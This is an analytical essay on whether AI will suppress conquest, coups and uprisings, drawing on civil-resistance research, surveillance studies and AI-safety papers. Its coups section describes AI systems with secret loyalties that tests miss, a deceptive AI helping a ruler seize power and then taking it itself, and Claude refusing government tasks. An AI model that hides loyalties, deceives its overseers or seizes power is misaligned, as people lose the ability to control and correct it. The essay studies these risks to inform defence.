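Outright conquest has become unusual. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and lost it within seven months, and Indonesia gave up East Timor in 1999 after 24 years. Some conquests have lasted, including China's takeover of Tibet in 1950–51 and North Vietnam's victory over the South in 1975, which also ended a civil war. More often, states have seized part of a neighbour's territory, as Russia did when it took Crimea in 2014.

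Invaders have also replaced governments without annexing the country. In 1979, Tanzania drove Idi Amin out of Uganda and Vietnam removed the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The United States overthrew the governments of Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, though the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021. Geddes and colleagues attribute 4% of autocratic endings to foreign imposition of this kind. Foreign armies have protected entrenched orders too. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

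None of the governments that foreign armies overthrew had nuclear weapons. Even with a weak conventional army, a nuclear state can threaten an invader with losses far greater than any possible gain. We can't be sure how much of the decline in conquest nuclear deterrence explains, because trade, international law and American power probably also contributed. But no change in conventional weapons will put nuclear states at much risk of conquest unless it also weakens that deterrence.

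Whether conquest reduces inequality depends on what the victor wants. The American occupation of Japan after 1945 broke up large estates and business empires, but a conqueror can just as easily give such estates to its own supporters.

Automating armies might make attacks more likely. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that democracies choose their wars carefully because critics can speak out and voters can punish leaders for failure. A leader who risks only machines would have less to fear from grieving families. Occupation could also become easier if robots could police a hostile population. But defenders could use robots too, so whether conquest becomes easier depends on which side gains more from them.

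### A temporary lead

The most immediate danger is that one state briefly gets much better military AI than its rivals. That state might attack because it expects its rivals to catch up, or they might attack first because they fear what it will do with its lead. This fear could lead even a state with no plans for conquest to start a war.

This scenario assumes that the lead is large enough to win a war and that the leader can turn better AI into working weapons before it loses that lead. Software can improve in weeks, but building hundreds of thousands of robots takes factories and time. The scenario also assumes that rivals can't quickly steal or copy the technology. If they can, the leader may never be confident enough to attack.

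Besides winning on the battlefield, the leader would have to find a nuclear power's submarines and mobile missile launchers, disable the systems that order a launch, or shoot down whatever the other side fired. Even a very good defence might not be enough. If the victim still had 100 warheads after the first strike, and each had an independent 1% chance of reaching its target, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that to about 10%, the defence would have to stop all but one in a thousand.

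These figures are invented, and failures in a real defence would not be independent, because a single software flaw could let many warheads through at once. The attacker also couldn't test the whole system before relying on it. So a short lead is much more dangerous for countries without nuclear weapons. But a nuclear state that believed its deterrent was about to become useless would have a strong reason to act while the deterrent still worked.

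### Lasting defence dominance

AI might instead make territory so easy to defend that conquest ceases. MacAskill considers this possibility in an essay for Forethought and notes that earlier periods of defence dominance were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them. He thinks advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, most plausibly once people settle other star systems, which might be extremely hard to attack from so far away. Whoever first acquired each system could then keep it indefinitely.

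On Earth, the best current evidence for defence dominance comes from Ukraine, where a handful of soldiers supported by drones can hold several kilometres of front. Livingstone reports a Ukrainian estimate that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for every square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region. Ukraine's defence minister wants to raise the figure above 200, a level he thinks would make further advances impossible.

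We doubt that this evidence extends to automated armies. Russia's losses are hard to sustain partly because they are people. An attacker with robots would lose equipment instead, and could keep attacking for as long as its factories replaced that equipment faster than the defender destroyed it. Operation Vivaldi, in which the Third Army Corps said it regained 277 square kilometres, also shows that attackers can still adapt.

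Defence dominance would last only if no later invention favoured the attacker, which is a lot to assume when technology is changing very fast. That assumption would become more plausible if progress eventually slowed because there was little left to discover. Nuclear deterrence already gives some states similar safety, although it works by threatening punishment rather than stopping an attack. AI could remove that protection by making missile defence reliable, even if it also made countries hard to invade by land.

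A defence-dominant world would keep many separate political orders in place. An unpopular dictatorship could survive next to a much richer democracy because neither could conquer the other. Each would still face any internal threats that AI had not removed.

### One country outgrowing the rest

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that one country might become more powerful than the rest of the world combined without conquering anyone. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, a country that starts 20% ahead stays 20% ahead. But Davidson argued that after AGI, if AI systems can do research and build more AI systems, a larger economy might also grow at a faster percentage rate and so widen its lead.

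A simple model makes the difference clear. Let an economy's growth rate be proportional to its size, so that

dY/dt = kY²

where Y is output and k is a constant. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t). Suppose one country starts with an output of 120 and another with 100, and k is 0.001, which gives them initial growth rates of 12% and 10% a year. After five years they have reached 300 and 200. After eight years they have reached 3,000 and 500, and the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 55% to 86%.

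No real economy could follow this equation for long, because output becomes infinite shortly afterwards. Limits on energy, materials or construction speed would slow growth first. If that happened early, the follower would have time to catch up. The model also assumes that ideas don't cross borders. If the smaller countries shared their technology and traded freely, they would act more like one large economy, which could start out bigger than the leader. A leading country would therefore need to keep its best AI to itself, control something the others needed, or face rivals who failed to cooperate.

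MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could soon become decisive in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. He expects one country or alliance to end up far more powerful than all the others. We think this is plausible if growth accelerates, but espionage, export of the technology or rivals who can see what is happening could erase the small initial lead.

Nuclear weapons don't directly prevent a country from growing. A weaker state could threaten war unless the leading country slowed down, but it would be risking its own destruction to stop another country from building data centres and factories, so the leading country might not believe the threat. The weaker state could still use its arsenal to protect its own territory until the leading country learned how to neutralise those weapons. A country with several times everyone else's industrial output would have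 far more resources to devote to this. If it succeeded, it would be a hegemon, able to overthrow almost any other government it chose.

### Treaties enforced by AI

States could also agree to stop competing by force. They have often tried, but a government can break a treaty when it becomes stronger or its leaders change. A country that expects to become weaker knows this, so it may prefer to fight now than trust a promise. An AI-enforced treaty is supposed to remove this reason to fight by making the promise very hard to break.

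MacAskill outlines how a treaty enforced by AI might work. Two countries would agree on terms and design the AI systems that run their armies and police to uphold those terms. Each would then inspect the other's systems to verify that they had this goal, using much better methods than we have now for understanding what goes on inside an AI. The systems would refuse orders that broke the treaty, even from their own government. Both countries might want such a treaty because it would spare them the losses of war and economic conflict. It could last for a fixed period or indefinitely.

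The inspectors would have to tell a loyal system from one trained to look loyal. The treaty would also require close monitoring of chips, energy and industry, because a country could show its rival a million treaty-abiding robots while making others in a secret factory. Someone would also have to decide what the treaty meant in situations its drafters never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal to keep copies of an original AI mind and consult them might help with that, but only if both sides had already accepted the AI's judgment.

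Nuclear deterrence could make such a treaty easier to reach. Two countries that can each destroy the other have good reason to negotiate, and if both keep some warheads, a little undetected cheating is less likely to be fatal. Bargaining would be much harder if one side expected to escape deterrence, because a future hegemon might see no reason to accept limits. The best time for an agreement may therefore be before anyone knows who will win.

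The effect on resets inside each country would depend on the treaty's terms. A treaty against invasion would end only the threat from outside. Governments might also ask for a clause promising to help keep each other in power, as European monarchs sometimes did after 1815. If AI enforced that clause, it could protect both governments from their own people.

We think AI would preserve conquest during the transition and could make it more common, especially against countries without nuclear weapons. States with a temporary lead would be tempted to attack, and automation would reduce the number of their own people killed in doing so. After the transition, whether conquest continues depends on how the competition between states ends. Lasting defence dominance, an unchallenged hegemon or an enforceable treaty would each suppress it, though a hegemon might first carry out a last round of conquest.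 Without any of these, rival states with automated armies could keep overthrowing one another indefinitely. We think suppression is more likely than not in the long run, because any one of the three would be enough, but all of them rely on technology that nobody has yet built.

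## Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders in coups and revolutions

A ruler who is safe from foreign armies still depends on people at home to carry out orders. About half of the autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010 ended in a coup or a popular uprising. In both, the outcome usually depended on whether soldiers, police or officials refused orders or changed sides. If machines did their work, a ruler might no longer have to worry about such defections.

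### How a regime loses its army

Protesters can rarely beat a modern army, but they seldom need to, because a government can't clear a square without officers who will give the order, soldiers who will shoot, and drivers and signallers who will get them there. Any of them may hesitate because they think the order is wrong, have relatives in the crowd, or fear punishment if the government falls. Once soldiers expect the government to fall, none of them wants to have fired on its behalf, and their refusals make its fall more likely.

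Coup plotters exploit the same fear. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers try to end up on the winning side because they don't want to fight their colleagues. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the senior generals support them. They may also gather the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

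A small part of an army can take over a country when the soldiers who oppose it don't know whether others would join them in resisting. Suppose a tenth of the army backs a coup and two-thirds would rather keep the old government. The two-thirds could easily win a battle, but each of them would have to know that the others would fight too. Asking around is dangerous when the new rulers may already be in charge, so most of them do nothing.

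### East Germany, Bangladesh and Madagascar

In autumn 1989, crowds gathered in Leipzig every Monday after prayers at the Nikolai Church. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched. The authorities had assembled around 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and a militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to stop the protests by armed force. Some militiamen failed to report for duty. Three local Communist Party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz of the national leadership promised to call back. By the time he did, Hackenberg had told his forces to hold back.

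The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later. On 9 November a party spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross the border immediately, and thousands went to the crossings in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the officer on duty at Bornholmer Strasse, couldn't get clear orders from his superiors and opened the gate. The more than 300,000 Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks, although Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising there in 1953.

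Hardly anyone involved changed sides, but officials hesitated, and the regime could not act without them. With automated police, the result in Leipzig might have depended on a default setting that somebody chose years earlier. Machines with a standing order to disperse crowds would not have needed Krenz to call back, while machines that required explicit permission to use force would have held back, as Hackenberg's men did.

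In Bangladesh, students began protesting in the summer of 2024 against a rule reserving 30% of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them. The government cut off the internet, imposed a curfew and sent in the army. The Supreme Court then scrapped most of the quota, but by then so many people had died that the protesters wanted the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to leave office. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that the violence may have killed as many as 1,400 people.

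On the night of 4 August, the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, held an online meeting with his generals and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown, and she fled to India the next day. Hasina had appointed Waker-uz-Zaman, her relative by marriage, less than two months earlier, but his personal ties to her didn't prevent his defection. The police were still shooting on the day she left, but the army's refusal alone was enough because the government couldn't hold the capital without its troops.

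Protests began in Madagascar in September 2025 over cuts to water and electricity. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protests continued. On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT told other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot, and then joined the crowds. The next day it announced that it controlled the armed forces. Rajoelina left the country, parliament impeached him on 14 October, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power.

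CAPSAT handles personnel and administration for the army, so it is an unlikely unit to decide who governs. But it had also mutinied in 2009, when it helped bring Rajoelina to power. Protesters forced him out in 2025, but the soldiers who defected chose his successor. Researchers counting how regimes end could reasonably classify this case as either an uprising or a coup.

### The evidence on civil resistance

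Three cases in which defection worked can't show how often it decides the outcome. The best-known data are in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so members of the security forces are more likely to know somebody taking part. Soldiers also have less reason to defect to a campaign that attacks them.

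An earlier article based on the same project estimated that defections by security forces made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed. This must refer to odds rather than probabilities, because 46 times a 3% chance would be more than 100%. If a campaign had a 40% chance of success without defections, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that chance to about 97%.

The true effect is probably smaller. Soldiers often abandon a government because it is already losing, so some of these campaigns would have won anyway. The estimate also comes from a modest number of very different campaigns. Still, the governments in Bangladesh and Madagascar survived weeks of protest and then fell within days of a defection, which is hard to explain if soldiers were only reacting to a government's collapse.

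Nonviolent campaigns have recently become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that about 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Beissinger's finding that revolutions now succeed more often doesn't contradict this, since he compares much longer periods.

Chenoweth gives several reasons for the fall. Average peak participation in campaigns dropped from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Campaigns also rely more on street protests and less on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation. Governments have learned from each other how to respond, for instance by provoking protesters into violence. A smaller or more violent movement gives soldiers less reason to refuse orders. These changes came before any government could replace its soldiers with machines, so AI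 would weaken a kind of reset that was already failing more often.

### Numbers and cohesion

Critics of the view that revolutions succeed through sheer numbers argue that the American, French and Bolshevik revolutionaries had no overwhelming numerical advantage over the government's forces. In the critics' account, the revolutionaries won because they were more united and better coordinated, and struck while their opponents were still preparing. If the critics are right, a small and determined group might still win even if the government's robots cancel out a crowd's numbers.

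An army's size on paper means little if most of it doesn't fight. Suppose a government has 10,000 soldiers but only 1,000 obey when the fighting starts, while 4,000 of the rebels' 5,000 supporters turn up. The rebels then outnumber the government's forces four to one, despite starting with half as many people. Revolutionaries also seldom have to destroy the army, because much of it stays at home and the new government then takes it over.

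A government's human soldiers may be less united than its opponents, and nobody can be sure how many will obey until they are ordered to act. An automated army would turn up in full, so rebels could no longer win by relying on most of the government's forces to stay away. Unity would still help a small group that could break into the system controlling the machines, but this would be closer to a coup than a popular revolution, and the group wouldn't need public support.

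### Forces loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer have to persuade people to carry out his orders.

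They don't expect AI systems to be loyal to a leader by default. The public and the courts would press for systems that obey the law, especially in the army. But leaders have an interest in obedient systems, and a war or other emergency could lead to their deployment before the rules were settled. Someone might also build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. The danger depends on how much of the force is automated, who maintains the systems and whose orders take priority.

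A coup could succeed even if the army were mostly human. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have been enough in past coups, as long as other forces stayed out of the way. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of a country's military AI systems might be enough if they were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. In a coup, that default would help whichever side had a few machines that would act, even though doing nothing seems cautious and saved lives in Leipzig.

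Crushing a national uprising takes more force than seizing a capital, because protesters may fill the streets of dozens of cities for weeks. A few robot battalions can't be in all of them, so a partly automated government would still need human police in most places, and those police could refuse orders. But it could send its machines where it trusted its people least, such as the presidential palace or the city where a mutiny had begun.

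Robots also need ammunition, power, spare parts and software updates, and for now they depend on people for these, as in Ukraine. If technicians refused to service the machines, an automated army could eventually stop working, and CAPSAT shows how much power an administrative unit can have. But a ruler might need the robots for only three days to arrest the opposition and occupy parliament, and well-maintained machines could probably last that long without further servicing. Maintenance crews are therefore a much better check on years of repression than on a quick coup.

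This check would also disappear if robots could do the repairs. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. At that lower price, a ruler could afford to automate the workshops as well as the infantry, though robots would first have to get much better at manual work.

The machines would also need a rule for conflicting orders. In one scenario from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, a government buys robot soldiers during a military crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots follow illegal orders. Davidson thinks that programming such robots to obey the president might be legal under current American law. That would be a big change from today's US military, whose personnel, he says, feel strongly bound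 by the law and the constitution and expect their colleagues to feel the same.

All of this assumes that developers can make an AI system loyal to a chosen person. An imperfectly aligned AI army might ignore its ruler when he most needed it. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that misalignment would not necessarily prevent a coup, because a deceptive AI system might help a ruler take power and later take it for itself.

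### Officials and slow coups

A head of state can also dismantle a democracy gradually, without deploying soldiers. In what Davidson calls an executive coup, the leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters until nobody can stop him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020.

These leaders need officials to carry out their plans, such as tax inspectors to investigate opponents and election officials to accept a false count. These officials can refuse, leak documents or work slowly. A leader usually has to offer them some ideology or justification, which limits how openly he can grab power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that replacing such people with obedient AI would remove this limit, and are particularly worried about bodies such as electoral commissions, whose job is to check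 the executive.

Officials may well lose the ability to refuse orders before soldiers do, perhaps long before. AI systems already do a great deal of office work, while no robot can fully replace a soldier. A government could also automate one office at a time and describe each step as a way to save money.

### Building refusal into machines

If machines take over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could try to make the machines refuse some orders too. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the person instructing them wants them to. The paper calls the alternative "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their employer and willing to commit crimes for him. They might lack the fear of prison and the second thoughts that can stop human henchmen. The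 paper argues that the requirement matters most for AI that exercises government power, because a government that could break the law without human accomplices would be very hard to restrain.

Law-following AI would be a good defence against coups, since coups are almost always illegal. It would help uprisings much less. In Bangladesh the government had declared a curfew and authorised its forces to shoot people who broke it. A machine that followed the government's reading of the law might have fired on the crowd when human soldiers would not. The mutiny in Madagascar was illegal, so an army of law-following AI would presumably have stayed loyal to the president.

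Lawyers can dispute this, because many unjust orders also violate constitutions or international law. After reunification, German courts convicted border guards who had shot people trying to leave East Germany, even though East German law had appeared to permit the shootings. But a machine would need to recognize that an order was illegal when it was given, probably while its own government and courts insisted it was legal. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law first. Strict obedience to law could therefore make existing governments safer from coups and protests.

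In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it tries to train into its Claude models. The document goes further than the law requires. Anthropic notes in it that people trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. It worries that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, so it wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the action is open or concealed.

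The constitution also limits how Claude may resist. Claude can decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not use sabotage or deception to stop its developers from correcting, retraining or shutting it down. This limit is reasonable because developers can't yet verify that a model's judgment is sound, and a model that fought its overseers whenever it thought them illegitimate could be very dangerous if it was wrong. But it means Claude could refuse to fire on the crowd and still not stop anyone from training a replacement that would obey the order. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so specialised models could have different rules.

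OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, places OpenAI's own boundaries above instructions from the businesses and individuals who use its models. The 2025 version ruled out helping with severe harms such as mass surveillance and persecution, and said that AI should not erode participation in civic life. These boundaries would hinder a would-be dictator who was only a customer, but they would do less to stop someone who controlled OpenAI or could force the company to rewrite them.

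Even a model with excellent rules might not detect that it was helping with a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that much of the work would look like ordinary lobbying or security research. A soldier in Leipzig could see the crowd in front of him, but a model asked to plan fuel deliveries might have no information about what the trucks were for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that AI companies record how people use their systems and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions, instead of relying on refusals alone.

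### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over who should decide what a military AI system may refuse to do. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. A ruler could use autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to replace unreliable soldiers and police, although neither of Anthropic's prohibitions mentioned coups.

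The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused the day before the deadline. In early March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had become more suspicious of Anthropic after one of the company's executives asked a contractor what role Claude had played in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch.

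The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, according to the company's court brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026). But on 25 September, two of the three judges hearing the other case at the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion under a broader law on procurement security (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

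The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that intentions didn't matter under this law. They also gave little weight to the absence of a kill switch, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one through training. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer had warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

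Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering sabotage and deception, and thought a supplier that openly enforced limits on its product was doing neither. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was moving to models tuned for military use. By early October, before the litigation had finished, it had stopped using Claude, which had helped analyse intelligence in a system called Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,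 argued in late November that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that can veto lawful military operations holds a great deal of unaccountable power. The danger of one person controlling an army also exists when that person runs a technology company. A country at war could also lose lives if its software refused a lawful order.

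But the dispute also shows that a supplier's refusal is a weak check when the customer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, without dismissing any soldiers. If several companies can supply good enough models, a government needs only one of them to agree to its terms. Refusal would be a stronger check if all the suppliers had similar limits, or if Congress wrote the limits into law so that a company didn't lose its contracts by accepting them.

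### Thousands of copies with one set of rules

Human soldiers each decide whether to obey, although they watch each other closely. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they will tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose a ruler needs ten army units to put down an uprising, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If copies of a single model control all ten, and that model has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 70%.

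The comparison reverses when a coup needs only a few units. If any two of the ten are enough and each decides independently, the plotters are almost certain to find two that will join. With copies of a single model, their chance is still only 70%, and good training might reduce it much further. A well-designed model could therefore be better than human soldiers at preventing a coup by a small faction, because plotters could not search for the few copies willing to join them. It would be worse than soldiers at restraining a ruler who had already set its rules.

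Real units don't decide independently, since one mutiny encourages others. Mutinies start among the soldiers themselves and can spread in a night, as one did in Madagascar. By contrast, the people who write a model's rules and train it decide before the crisis begins how all its copies will respond. If a model unexpectedly refused, they could retrain it and send the new version to every machine at once, while a general has no comparable way to change the minds of a whole army.

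Using several models would restore some of the old variety. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy AI from more than one developer and that no single person should control enough of it to stage a coup. Major orders could require approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto the orders. If each model independently had a 30% chance of refusing, a ruler who needed three models to obey would have a 34% chance of success, compared with 70% for one model. But the models might not be very independent if their developers trained them on similar data or had to accept the same government contract.

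With the AI available in December 2026, people still carry most of the weapons and make most of the arrests, so AI preserves both uprisings and coups. Once machines can do nearly all of this work, AI would probably suppress uprisings that depend on soldiers and officials defecting. Rulers have little reason to buy an army that might side with the crowd, and even the best current proposals for machines that refuse orders are better suited to stopping illegal seizures of power than to helping people overthrow a government that controls the law. Traditional officers' coups would also become much rarer, because officers would have fewer troops to win over. The people able to stage a coup would then be those who could change the machines' rules.

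## Surveillance and the ability to organise an uprising

A government that finds the organisers of an uprising early may never have to order soldiers to fire on a crowd, so surveillance could suppress uprisings even while armies are still made up of humans who can refuse. Watching a population closely used to take a great many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million, and the protests of 1989 still overwhelmed it. With AI, far fewer people can do the same work. Whether that makes uprisings rarer depends partly on why they start so suddenly.

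### Why revolutions surprise everyone

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran asked why hardly anyone foresaw the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. Early in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

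Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people hide their real political views out of fear, so nobody knows how many others share them. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of lying about what they believe. They ignore their own effect on who governs, because one person's support hardly matters. While the opposition looks weak, most people who hate the government support it in public. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer, and people with milder objections join too.

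A government can therefore lose most of its public support within weeks even if few people have changed their minds. Kuran shows that a rise in private discontent can make a revolution possible but can't start one alone. Something must also change what people expect others to do, or what they stand to gain or lose by joining in. This would explain why so many famines and economic slumps pass without a revolt.

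The theory is hard to test because it concerns opinions that people are hiding, and anyone can point to hidden opposition after a revolution. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* describes a computer simulation of Kuran's theory that produced the expected rare but sweeping cascades. Their likelihood depended on how much citizens knew about everyone else. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it caused any particular revolution.

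### Ten people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple way to analyse such cascades. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose ten angry people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first starts protesting alone, which is enough for the second to join, and those two are enough for the third, and so on until all ten are protesting.

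If the police detain the first person that morning, nobody starts, because the next most willing person is waiting for one other to go first. The other nine go home as angry as they were before.

If r is the number of people who have joined so far, and F(r) is the number whose threshold is r or lower, then the number who will have joined at the next step is

rₜ₊₁ = F(rₜ)

With all ten people present, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on, and the protest grows by one person at each step. Without the first person, F(0) = 0, so the protest never starts.

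The average level of anger is therefore a poor guide to what a crowd will do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that people who badly want to act together may still wait in frustration for someone to throw the first rock. Yet a group of 100, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, will all join, even though they are much less keen on average than the people who wait.

Early detection can matter more than force. One arrest before a protest achieves as much as ten afterwards, and a government that fails to act early may have to confront 100,000 people in its capital with troops who might not obey.

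But the example makes the police's task unusually easy, because it has only one instigator. Suppose three of the ten would start alone and the rest have thresholds from 1 to 7. Detaining one or two of the three would change almost nothing, because everyone still free would join. If a country had 20 such instigators and the police had an independent 95% chance of finding each, they would find all 20 only about 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

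Some people who set off uprisings have no record of activism. Tunisia's revolution began in December 2010 after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. Watching known dissidents would not have led the police to him.

### Arresting a few instead of paying many

Citizens who hide their views from each other also hide them from the ruler. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu Xu, 2020) calls this the ruler's vertical information problem, as opposed to the horizontal one between citizens. A ruler who can't tell radicals from mildly unhappy moderates can't arrest only the radicals. It may be safer to spend money on public services for everyone, which wins over the moderates and leaves the radicals with few followers. Better surveillance makes it easier to find and imprison the radicals. A ruler who wanted to make an uprising impossible would ideally know what everyone thinks while citizens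 remained ignorant of each other's views.

Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase mainly set up population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and Xu compared changes in their counties with changes elsewhere. His estimates of the rise in public security spending range from about 4% to 12%. In the same counties, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere.

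The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Arrests of political activists there rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to other counties. The average was only 0.13, so these arrests nearly doubled. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu couldn't tell whether the police had already arrested most of the dissidents or whether the remaining ones had learned to hide.

The pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across China, and earlier political arrests did not predict which ones took part, so the comparison is reasonably good. The theory applies only to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar revenue. It implies that surveillance can hurt even people who never think of protesting, because the government has less reason to buy their support.

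Digital surveillance may also provoke less resentment than informers. In experiments that Xu described in a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), both kinds of surveillance deterred political participation. Because the digital kind feels less intrusive, he expects that governments can expand it quickly without much resistance.

### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI itself reduces unrest. It compares 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. About 28,000 of these contracts were for public security purchases from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

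Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. This makes the technology's effect on unrest hard to measure, because the places that buy the most also have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which police purchases can't affect. Some weather makes protests more likely, especially when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers could therefore check whether such weather increased unrest less in places that already had more facial recognition.

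A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, and by about half when police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that identifying people mattered more than filming them.

The estimate is not very precise. In the simplest analysis, the quarter reduction is significant only at the 10% level, although it is stronger with some other controls. Although the weather was random, AI purchases were not, so cities that bought more may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Most importantly, a weaker response to good protest weather is a much smaller effect than preventing a national revolution. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

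"AI-tocracy" found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The companies that won contracts after unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. Suppressing protest thus helped to pay for better AI, which the government could then use to suppress more protest.

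### Syria's choice between watching and cutting the connection

Surveillance can also change whom a government kills. The political scientist Anita Gohdes (2014) found that in Syrian governorates where the internet was fully accessible, about one in four killings by the state targeted a particular person, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no internet.

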